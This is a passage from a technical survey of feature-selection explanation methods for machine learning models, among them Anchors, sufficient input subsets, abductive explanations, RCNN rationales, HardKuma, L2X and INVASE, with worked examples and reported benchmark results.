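For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues prove that an idealised version of Anchors selects only words that count towards the prediction, starting with those that have the highest product of coefficient and rarity. They compared this ranking with the software's output on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB reviews, using Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity averaged 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32 respectively, but rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 for reviews that the classifier gave less than a 75% chance of being positive. When a classifier is very confident, its prediction stays the same after most of the words are removed,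 so many short rules pass the threshold and the software picks one more or less at random. Neural networks showed a similar pattern, with the gradient in place of the coefficient.

An anchor therefore need not contain the most important words, even for a simple model. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts "positive" if a review contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to each of them, while Anchors returns only "good". The anchor is correct, since "good" is enough for a positive prediction, but it does not show that the model also responds to "not" and "bad" together.

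### Reusing earlier explanations

Anchors was designed for models that run quickly. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, found that it took an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3 8B. Their method cuts this to 59 seconds by storing rules from earlier explanations.

MAnchors stores each input it has explained, along with an unfinished rule from the search whose precision is about 0.8. For a new input, it looks for a similar stored one. If it finds one, it replaces each word in the stored rule with the closest word in the new text, so a rule containing "best" might become one containing "nice". It then continues the normal search from that rule until the precision reaches 0.95. If it finds nothing similar, it runs Anchors from the beginning.

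On Llama 3 8B this took 87% fewer samples and was 8.74 times faster. The speedup was smaller for other models, at 4.56 and 2.91 times on two tasks with Gemma-2-2B and between 1.69 and 2.11 times for the smaller text, table and image models. The rules for Llama also grew from an average of 4.3 words to 5.4, because the search has to add more words when a borrowed word doesn't fit the new text.

These figures come with a much weaker guarantee than the one in the 2018 paper. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, so the search needs only 40% confidence that a rule's precision reaches 0.95. The 2018 paper required 95% confidence. Both methods used the same setting, so the comparison is fair, but either would take longer to provide the original guarantee. The explanation of an input can also depend on which inputs the user explained before it.

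### Sufficient input subsets

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) starts with the whole input and removes features, whereas Anchors starts with none and adds them. It looks for *sufficient input subsets* (SIS), which are small sets S with m(S) ≥ τ, where τ is now the score at which the model reaches its decision. Masked features are replaced with their average values in the data, so computing m(S) needs no sampling and always gives the same result for a given set.

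1. Mask each remaining feature in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the model's score least. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Put features back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches τ. These features are the first subset.
3. Mask the whole subset and repeat both steps on the remaining features. Stop when those features together no longer reach τ.

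The first pass over a review of 200 words takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs of the model, though a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. The elimination continues even after the score falls below τ, because removing more features can raise it again.

A backward search, which removes features, handles interactions between them better than a search that adds features. Adding "not" or "bad" alone may not raise the score, whereas a backward search starts with both words and keeps them if removing either lowers the score. After step 3, the features outside all the subsets no longer lead to the decision, so the subsets together are comprehensive. If the model would reach the decision even on the average input, the method returns nothing, because no part of the input is responsible.

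Carter and colleagues guarantee that no single feature can leave a subset without the score falling below τ. This does not make the subset minimal. Suppose τ is 0.7 and a sentiment model gives these scores to parts of the review "Not bad, good":

| Words left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| not, bad, good | 0.9 |
| not, bad | 0.6 |
| bad, good | 0.5 |
| not, good | 0.1 |
| good | 0.8 |
| not | 0.2 |
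| bad | 0.1 |

The search removes "good" first, because removing it lowers the model's score least, and then "bad". It never tries "good" alone, and it returns all three words although one of them would be sufficient.

It also misses subsets that overlap with one it has already found. In the earlier beer review, "Tastes" is enough together with either "good" or "refreshing". Once the search finds one pair, it masks "Tastes" and cannot find the other pair. Carter and colleagues accept this limit because the number of overlapping subsets could be very large.

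They tested SIS on beer reviews, DNA sequences and handwritten digits. When LIME and integrated gradients were limited to the number of words SIS selected, their selections often failed to reach τ, and they needed more words to reach it. This comparison favours SIS, which searches for exactly what the test measures. The DNA test is more independent because it compared the selected letters with binding patterns that biologists already knew. It used 422 networks, each predicting where a particular protein binds to DNA, and SIS came closer to the known patterns than the other methods.

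SIS can also show differences between models of similar accuracy. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional and a recurrent network to predict beer aroma ratings, and grouped the subsets each relied on. Some groups from the convolutional network contained only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the recurrent network relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma". A subset that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other.

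### Subsets that hold for every completion

Anchors tests a subset on a random sample of replacements, and SIS tests it on one. A third approach requires the prediction to stay the same for every possible value of the other features. If z is any input that agrees with x on the features in S, then

class of z = class of x, for every such z

Researchers call a minimal set of this kind a *sufficient reason* or an *abductive explanation*. In the review with five copies of "very", {"good"} is an anchor but not a sufficient reason, because the prediction changes in the one case where all five copies are gone. A sufficient reason would also need one "very".

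Sampling can't establish this property, since the one exception might never come up. The usual approach is to have a solver search for a counterexample, an input that agrees with x on S but gets a different class. If the solver proves that none exists, S is sufficient. For a network of ReLU units, the solver works with a set of linear inequalities. A unit that turns a into y = max(0, a), where a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, becomes

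y ≥ 0,  y ≥ a,  y ≤ Us,  y ≤ a − L(1 − s)

where s is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Each unit adds one such switch. Twenty units have about a million combinations of switches, and although a good solver rules out most of them without trying each, the time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

To find a minimal set, the search starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time, fixing a feature again if the solver finds a counterexample. One pass is enough because fixing more features leaves fewer possible completions, so any set that contains a sufficient one is also sufficient. Therefore, if no single feature can be removed from a sufficient set, no smaller subset of it is sufficient. One pass is not enough for SIS, because adding a word can make a passing set fail. For example, "good" can pass while "not good" fails.

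The result still depends on the order in which features are freed. Suppose a model approves a loan if 3a + 2b + c is at least 3, where a, b and c are 1 if the applicant has a steady job, savings and a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with all three, freeing the job first gives {savings, guarantor}, while freeing it last gives {job}. Both sets are minimal, but only {job} has the fewest features possible.

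How hard these problems are depends on the model. For a linear model like this one, checking a set is easy because it only requires giving every free feature its worst value and seeing whether the decision stays the same. For a neural network, checking is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Barceló, Monet and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for linear models, NP-complete for decision trees and harder still for neural networks (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). For neural networks, the problem combines a search over sets with a search over all completions of each set.

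Some researchers give up the guarantee to save time. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) uses a logic solver to select rules from the individual trees of an ensemble, and describes the result as a heuristic that imitates the model. Because each rule comes from a single tree, it can't guarantee how all the trees will vote.

Other methods limit what the guarantee covers. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied solvers to neural networks with a single small hidden layer. VeriX (2023) handles larger image classifiers by letting each pixel outside the subset change only slightly. This limit also avoids a weakness of the full definition, which counts meaningless images as completions and so can require a large part of the picture. But a pixel outside the subset may still matter if it changes by more than the limit.

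In 2025, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues sped up the search by first explaining a much smaller network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. They enlarge the small network only where it is too crude to give a useful answer. They, too, tested their method on classifiers of small images. Language models remain far too large for such searches in 2026. Llama 3 8B has more than 450,000 activation units for every token it processes, not counting its attention layers.

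## RCNN, which selects words before it predicts

Anchors and similar methods take a trained model and search for a subset of the input words that is sufficient for its prediction. Lei and colleagues make this search unnecessary by training a model whose predictor receives only the selected words.

### The model and its loss

For a review of n words, the model works in three steps:

1. The selector, a recurrent network, reads the whole review in both directions and gives each word t a selection probability pₜ.
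2. A random draw turns each probability into a 1 (keep the word) or a 0 (drop it). These numbers form the mask z = (z₁, …, zₙ).
3. The predictor, a separate recurrent network, reads the kept words in order and turns its final state into a rating ŷ.

In the independent version of the selector, whether one word is kept doesn't affect the choice of any other. In the recurrent version, a word's probability also depends on which earlier words the selector has kept, so it can learn to select phrases and to avoid choosing the same word twice. Both networks use *recurrent convolution*, which combines pairs of words even when they aren't adjacent, such as "not" and "good" in "not very good".

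Training uses only the reviewer's rating y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each mask, the cost is

cost(z) = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second is λ₁ times the number of selected words. The third is λ₂ times the number of *breaks*, which are points where a selected word is next to an unselected one.

In "The movie was very good.", the mask (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) keeps "very good". It selects two words and has one break, between "was" and "very". With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are among the values Lei and colleagues tried, the total penalty is 2 × 0.0003 + 1 × 0.0006 = 0.0012. The mask (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) keeps "movie" and "good". It also selects two words but has three breaks, so its penalty is 0.0024. For comparison, a prediction that is wrong by half a star has a squared error of 0.01.

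The penalty for breaks can lead the selector to keep words that the prediction doesn't need. For example, dropping "and" from "dark and creamy" would lower the total penalty by 0.0003 for the removed word but add 0.0012 for two new breaks. Keeping "and" therefore gives a lower penalty, even if the word has no effect on the rating. This makes the rationale easier to read, but it is not a minimal sufficient subset.

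The design guarantees that the dropped words never reach the predictor, and researchers have since used this property to test post-hoc explainers. But the selector takes the whole review as input, and its choices are unexplained. It may even pass the answer to the predictor through the words it selects, which a later section covers.

### Training through a random draw

The random draw in step 2 blocks backpropagation to the selector, because the mask does not change smoothly with the selection probabilities. If a word's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51, its sampled mask value usually stays the same, and if it changes, it jumps from 0 to 1. The derivative of the mask is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Ordinary backpropagation can still train the predictor once a mask is drawn.

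For the selector, Lei and colleagues minimise the expected cost, which averages over all possible masks and changes smoothly with the probabilities. Let θ stand for the selector's parameters and p(z) for the probability it gives to mask z. For a fixed mask, the cost doesn't depend on θ, so

∂/∂θ Σ p(z) cost(z) = Σ cost(z) ∂p(z)/∂θ

The sum has too many terms to compute, since a review of 145 words, the average length in their data, has more than 10⁴³ masks. However, the derivative of log p(z) is the derivative of p(z) divided by p(z), which gives

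∂p(z)/∂θ = p(z) ∂log p(z)/∂θ

Substituting this into the sum turns the gradient back into an average over masks:

Σ p(z) cost(z) ∂log p(z)/∂θ = E[ cost(z) ∂log p(z)/∂θ ]

We now need only draw a few masks, compute the expression in brackets for each, and take the mean. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

In the independent version, the network computes a score for each word and a sigmoid function turns the score into pₜ. The estimated gradient for that score is then simply

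cost(z) × (zₜ − pₜ)

The gradient estimate is correct on average, but a single draw can be far off. Suppose a review has one word, with a selection probability of 0.5, and the training loss is 0.3 if the selector keeps the word and 0.5 if it drops it. The two possible estimates are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Their average is −0.05, and since training moves against the gradient, this correctly raises the probability. But half of all draws give 0.15, which lowers it. The standard deviation is 0.2, four times the size of the gradient.

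Subtracting a constant from the cost can reduce this variance without changing the average, because zₜ − pₜ averages zero. With 0.4 subtracted, both estimates in the example become −0.05. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques as a possible improvement. Longer reviews add noise that no constant removes, because every word's estimate uses the same total cost. If a mask containing "ruby red" and an irrelevant "however" leads to a good prediction, the update pushes the selector equally toward keeping all three words. It takes many more draws to find that "however" made no difference.

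The model learned despite this noise. In the first passes through the data, the selector chose poor rationales, but after a few more passes its precision rose sharply. The recurrent version generally learned faster, but both versions ended up with similar results.

### Beer reviews and their annotations

The main experiment used about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Each reviewer gives up to five stars for a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and an overall rating. Julian McAuley and colleagues, who had used the data in 2012, supplied annotations showing which of these aspects each sentence describes in 994 reviews. Lei and colleagues used the annotations only for testing.

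The ratings for different aspects are strongly correlated, at 0.635 on average, because people who like a beer in one respect tend to like it in others. This makes it hard for a model to learn which words describe appearance from appearance ratings alone. If most good-looking beers also smell good, selecting "smells wonderful" lowers the prediction error too, and the training objective has no term that penalizes selecting words about the wrong aspect.

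Lei and colleagues therefore trained on a *de-correlated* subset of reviews for each aspect. They fitted a linear regression to predict one aspect's rating from the other four, then picked the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as reviews of beers that look good but smell bad. They stopped adding reviews at the point where the correlation would have risen steeply, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They did not test taste, because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 0.5.

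The table gives the precision of the rationales, the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. Each method selected 13% or 14% of the text for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The attention model selected its highest-weighted words, and the linear model selected its highest-weighted words and word pairs.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
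| Linear model (SVM) | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention model | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| RCNN, independent selector | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| RCNN, recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Precision here measures plausibility, since it compares the selected words with the sentences a person would point to. It is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts, so "the" scores as well as "ruby", and missing most of what the reviewer wrote about the aspect doesn't lower the score. In these results, the selector usually finds the right part of a review, at least when most of the misleading correlations have been removed from its training data.

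Selecting words reduced accuracy only slightly. In a separate test on all aspects together, the predictor's error with only a few words per review was close to that of the best network that used the full text.

A second experiment, which did not depend on annotated sentences, used questions from the Ubuntu forum AskUbuntu. Users often post long questions full of irrelevant detail, and the task was to find earlier questions on the same subject. Lei and colleagues measured this with mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the results. Using the whole body of each question gave 53.0, and the recurrent selector gave 54.6 with only 11.6% of the words. Users' own titles did better than either, at 60.0. The selected words included some error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help to identify a problem.

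### HardKuma: a mask that gradients can pass through

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, kept the selector and predictor but replaced the yes-or-no draw so that they could train both networks by backpropagation. Each word's mask value can be anything from 0 to 1 but is often exactly 0 or 1. The model multiplies each word's vector by its mask value, so 0 removes the word, 1 leaves it unchanged and 0.5 halves its vector.

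The mask comes from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector computes a and b for each word. Sampling then takes three steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

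The table shows three draws with a = b = 0.5.

| u | k | t | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector. For a given u, the mask is an ordinary function of a and b, so backpropagation can calculate how changing them would affect the prediction error. When step 3 cuts a value off at 0 or 1, the prediction error provides no gradient for that draw. The penalties still provide one, because they depend on the probability of a 0, which has a simple formula. With a = b = 0.5, that probability is about 16%.

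The same formula makes it possible to control how much text the model selects. The expected number of selected words is the sum of 1 − P(zₜ = 0) over all words. If the five words of the film review have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being dropped, the model expects to keep 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2 words, or 40% of the text. Bastings and colleagues set a target share r and train on

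prediction error + λ(R − r)

where R is the expected share. Instead of staying fixed, λ rises during training while the model selects more than the target and falls while it selects less. With RCNN, by contrast, a developer has to guess λ₁, train the model, see how many words it selects and try again. Bastings and colleagues attempted the same control with RCNN's yes-or-no masks, but training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

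On the beer reviews, HardKuma's precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate when it selected 13%, 7% and 7% of the words. The HardKuma paper's own version of RCNN scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5%, so the largest gain was on palate. HardKuma also predicted ratings more accurately than RCNN when both models selected little text, though the difference shrank as they selected more.

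They also tested HardKuma on classifying single sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words, it classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for RCNN and 47.4% for a network that read every word. Most of the words HardKuma dropped were neutral in sentiment.

HardKuma's selections are less clear than yes-or-no choices. When it makes a prediction, it gives each word a mask of 0, 1 or something in between, whichever outcome is most likely. If the mask is in between, the predictor receives a weakened copy of the word. The evaluation counts every word with a non-zero mask as selected, so words with masks of 0.2 and 1 both belong to the rationale.

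Many later models use another differentiable method, Gumbel-softmax sampling, which the section on L2X and INVASE explains.

### Select-then-predict models with transformers

Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that replacing the recurrent networks with a pretrained transformer made the rationales worse. They scored rationales for beer aroma with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of annotated words that the selector finds. Lei and colleagues' design scored 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network and 44.9 with three layers, but only 32.0 with BERT. These scores are not comparable with the 2016 precision figures, because F1 also penalises missed words and the data still contained the correlations between aspects.

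Some of BERT's rationales made little sense. In 12.4% of the test reviews, the model predicted the right class although its rationale contained at most a fifth of the annotated words and was at least half punctuation, prepositions, articles and similar words.

Yuan and colleagues blame the way a transformer mixes information. In every layer, each token takes in content from the others, and by the last layer the tokens' vectors are so alike that a selector can hardly tell them apart. They measured how much the vectors within a sentence vary and found a sharp drop in the final layer of several transformers. Their method, PLMR, uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers to select words, discarding some along the way, and the last five to predict. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which makes it less likely to adapt to bad rationales.

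With about 10% of the words, PLMR reached an F1 score of 64.0 for aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method using BERT. Selection also worked best near the middle of the network, as the paper's explanation predicts. But splitting one network into a selector and a predictor makes it less certain that the predictor uses only the selected words. After seven layers, the vector of a kept word also contains information about dropped ones. The paper's formulas apply the mask to the original text, which would keep that information out. If the later layers instead continue from the mixed vectors, the predictor also receives information about words outside the rationale.

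Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, study a different difficulty, which is that the selector and predictor depend on each other to learn. The selector learns which words are useful from the predictor's errors, but the predictor can learn only from the words the selector gives it. Both perform poorly at the start of training, and a small network may never get past this stage. Their method, REKD, first trains a large select-then-predict model as a teacher. A smaller student then learns to match the correct labels, the teacher's selection probability for each feature, and the teacher's final prediction.

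They tested this with three sizes of BERT on IMDB film reviews and three sizes of vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A vision transformer divides each image into patches (196 here), so the selector picks patches instead of words. The models selected about 10% of the text or 15% of the patches. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

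| Model | Whole input | Rationale only | Rationale only, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, film reviews | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| BERT Small, film reviews | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| BERT Mini, film reviews | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| ViT Base, photographs | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| ViT Small, photographs | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| ViT Tiny, photographs | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |

The largest models lost little by predicting from a rationale. ViT Tiny lost 17 percentage points but recovered most of them with a teacher. The teacher's selections mattered far more than its predictions. ViT Small reached 96.7% when it imitated only the selections, but fell to 70.2% when it imitated only the predictions, well below its result without a teacher.

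On the film reviews, both students did better with a tenth of the text than the same networks did with all of it. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain patterns that the full-text models missed. But the comparison is uneven because the full-text models had no teacher. A small network that read the whole review and imitated a larger one might have improved just as much.

BERT can therefore predict almost as accurately from a tenth of a review as from all of it, as Dai and Goebel found, and still choose words that people would not, as Yuan and colleagues found. Dai and Goebel argue that disagreement with people should not count against a rationale. If a model has learned to predict cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report, a rationale that consists of that name is accurate and shows the user why not to trust the prediction. They prefer to judge rationales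 by how accurately a model predicts from a fixed share of the input. Their example is a convincing objection to using plausibility to measure faithfulness. But prediction accuracy is also a flawed measure, as they acknowledge, because a selector and predictor that have developed a private code can score well on it.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, drop the rule that the predictor sees only the rationale. They train a single transformer to classify the full text and, in the same pass, give every word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each class. To train the masks, they make two altered copies of the text, one with the words outside the rationale blended into a neutral filler and the other with the words inside it blended the same way. The model classifies both copies, and training rewards masks that lead it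 to the correct class on the first copy but not on the second. The classifier itself learns only from unaltered texts, so a bad mask can't harm its accuracy.

They also replace the penalty on breaks. In their experience, making it stronger soon led models to select every word or none. In their model, each word i has a weight wᵢ that spreads to its neighbours, and the mask value of word j is

mⱼ = sigmoid( Σ wᵢ exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ) )

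where d(i, j) is the distance between the two words and σᵢ sets how far the influence of word i reaches. A penalty on small values of σᵢ makes the masks smooth, so the model tends to select whole stretches of text.

On 2,000 film reviews, this model classified with an F1 score of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for a transformer version of Lei and colleagues' design and 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead over the ordinary classifier to variation between training runs. The model's rationales also matched human annotations better than the older design's did, with word-level F1 scores of 0.544 and 0.508 respectively.

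However, because the classifier receives the whole text, this design does not guarantee that a prediction depends on the words in the rationale, and its faithfulness has to be tested like that of a post-hoc explainer. Brinner and Zarrieß removed between 5% and 95% of the words, starting with those that had the highest mask values. This lowered the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.851, compared with 0.210 for the older design. The test favors their model, which is trained to produce almost the same effect. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring words, the two designs were about equal on film reviews. On abstracts of biology papers, the new model's probability for the correct class fell by 0.088 on average, while that of the older design rose by 0.052.

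## L2X and INVASE, which train a network to select features

After training, RCNN's selector picks the words of a new review in a single pass. L2X and INVASE apply the same idea to tables and images as well as text. Researchers call such methods *amortised* because the selector is trained once and then used for all later explanations. LIME and KernelSHAP instead repeat their whole fitting procedure for each input.

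*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which explains a target model that is already trained. L2X explained 10,000 inputs in less time than LIME or KernelSHAP, even including its training time. But it needs a large set of inputs to learn from, and users have to retrain the selector if they change the target model.

### What L2X maximises

L2X looks for the k features that reveal the most about the model's output. It measures this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

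I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X_S)

Here Y is the model's output, X_S is the selected features, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

Features have to be judged together, as the exclusive-or function shows. It returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
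| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, the output has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing only that x₁ is 0 leaves the first two rows, so the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the output, and a method that scores features one at a time would discard both, even though together they carry 1 bit.

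Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible selector picks, for each input x, the set S of size k that minimises the average of −log P(Y | x_S) over the outputs the model gives for x. That average equals a term that doesn't depend on S plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction from all of x and its prediction from x_S alone. L2X therefore trains its selector to pick the k features that come closest to being a sufficient subset.

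### A bound that a network can compute

Computing the mutual information requires P(Y | x_S), the average of the model's predictions over all inputs that share the selected features. This is usually unknown. L2X replaces it with the prediction Q(Y | x_S) of a second network. Since H(Y) doesn't depend on the selection, maximising the mutual information means maximising E[log P(Y | X_S)], and

E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

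The inequality holds because the difference between the two sides is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Adding H(Y) to the right side therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In the exclusive-or example, suppose the selector picks both inputs and the second network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The bound is then 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. As the second network improves, the bound rises towards 1.

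L2X trains both networks to raise this bound. In principle each subset needs its own Q, but there are more than 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words from a 400-word text. Chen and colleagues therefore use one network for all subsets and set the features outside S to zero.

### Gumbel-softmax masks

As in RCNN, the selector in L2X chooses features at random, which blocks backpropagation to the selector. RCNN solves this with REINFORCE, whereas L2X uses *Gumbel-softmax* sampling, which Chen and colleagues prefer because its gradient estimates vary less in practice.

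Suppose the selector gives each feature i a probability pᵢ, and one feature has to be drawn. There is an exact way to do this with random noise. Draw a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature, turn it into Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and pick the feature with the highest log pᵢ + Gᵢ. Feature i then wins with probability pᵢ. Picking the highest value is still a jump, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth formula:

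Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The *temperature* τ sets how close the result is to a yes-or-no choice. The table shows one draw among three words.

| Word | pᵢ | uᵢ | log pᵢ + Gᵢ | Cᵢ at τ = 1 | Cᵢ at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 0.378 | 0.012 |
| very | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.586 | 0.988 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.49 | 0.036 | 0.000 |

At τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, the draw puts almost all its weight on "very". As in HardKuma, all the randomness comes from the uᵢ, so backpropagation can reach the selector.

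To select k features, L2X makes k such draws and gives each feature the highest value it received across the draws. It then multiplies the features by these values before passing them to the second network. Two draws can pick the same feature, so a training mask may select fewer than k features. With the probabilities in the table, two draws would pick the same feature 46% of the time. To explain a new input, L2X makes no draws and returns the k features with the highest selector weights, so an explanation always has k features.

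### INVASE and the price of a feature

The right k may differ from one input to the next. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, therefore let the number of features vary. Their goal is the smallest set S for which the prediction from x_S has the same distribution as the prediction from all of x. Since exact equality is too strict to train on, INVASE minimises

E[ KL( P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | x_S) ) + λ|S| ]

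where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and |S| is the number of selected features. The divergence is the same quantity that L2X reduces, so the two methods differ mainly in how they limit the selection. L2X has a fixed budget of k features, while INVASE charges a price λ for each one.

INVASE has three networks, described in detail by Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*. For each training example:

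1. The selector reads the whole input and gives every feature its own probability of selection.
2. An independent random draw for each feature produces the mask s.
3. The predictor reads the selected features and the mask, and predicts the output. It needs the mask to tell a masked feature from one whose real value is zero.
4. The baseline network reads the whole input and also predicts the output.
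5. Backpropagation improves the predictor and the baseline network. The selector's parameters θ move against the gradient estimate

   (L_pred − L_base + λ|S|) × ∂log π(s | x)/∂θ

L_pred and L_base are the two networks' losses, −log of the probability they gave the right answer, and π(s | x) is the probability with which the selector draws the mask s. This is REINFORCE, with L_base replacing the constant from the RCNN example. Some inputs are hard to predict from any features, and without the subtraction a high loss on such an input would discourage whichever mask the selector happened to draw. (The baseline network has nothing to do with the baseline input of integrated gradients.)

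Suppose λ is 0.1, and adding a feature raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.9. The loss falls from 0.223 to 0.105, a drop of 0.118, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for adding the feature. Adding another feature that raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the loss by only 0.054, which is less than the penalty. An input whose prediction depends on many features can therefore get a longer explanation than one whose prediction depends on a single feature. The penalty λ|S| jumps whenever a feature enters or leaves the set, but REINFORCE still works because it uses only the penalty's value, not its derivative.

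λ is no easier to choose than k. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, note that the best value is difficult to find in practice.

### Data with known answers

Synthetic data let researchers check a selector's choices, because a known formula determines which features matter. Chen and colleagues used four such datasets. In the first, a noisy version of exclusive-or, the label depends on the product of two normally distributed features, and so on whether their signs agree. In the second, "orange skin", the label depends on the sum of four squared features, so one class surrounds the other like a peel. In the third, it depends on a sum of different non-linear functions of four features. In the fourth, the value of a *switch* feature determines whether the label follows the orange-skin formula or the additive one, each applied to its own four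 features.

They trained a neural network on each dataset, explained its predictions, and recorded the median rank each method gave the features that mattered. L2X did best on the additive and switch data, tied for first with DeepLIFT and SHAP on exclusive-or, and was among the most stable methods on orange skin, where all the methods did well. However, a method can miss some of the features that matter without worsening its median rank. If five features matter and a method ranks them 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking. On the switch data, a method could therefore leave out the switch feature every time and still get the best possible score.

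Yoon's tests count the errors directly. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the percentage of relevant features that a method selects, and the *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the percentage of selected features that are irrelevant. There are 11 features, and six datasets:

- Syn1 is exclusive-or, using X₁ and X₂.
- Syn2 is orange skin, using X₃ to X₆.
- Syn3 is additive, using X₇ to X₁₀.
- Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 combine two of these, and the sign of X₁₁ determines which one applies. Syn4 switches between Syn1 and Syn2, Syn5 between Syn1 and Syn3, and Syn6 between Syn2 and Syn3.

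Each cell gives the TPR and then the FDR, in percent.

| Dataset | INVASE | L2X | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 |
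| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 |

On exclusive-or, LIME did no better than picking two of the 11 features at random, which would find 18% of the relevant ones. L2X and INVASE found both every time. (Yoon gives k = 4 for this dataset, but L2X can only have reached an FDR of 0% with k = 2.)

Exclusive-or becomes much harder when there are more features, because no single feature is informative on its own and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 55 among 11 features to 4,950 among 100. When Yoon added 89 irrelevant features, L2X's TPR on Syn1 fell to 6.1%, while INVASE still selected both features. But INVASE also got worse on the switch data, where its TPR on Syn4 fell to 66.3% and its FDR rose to 40.5%.

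### The cost of a fixed k

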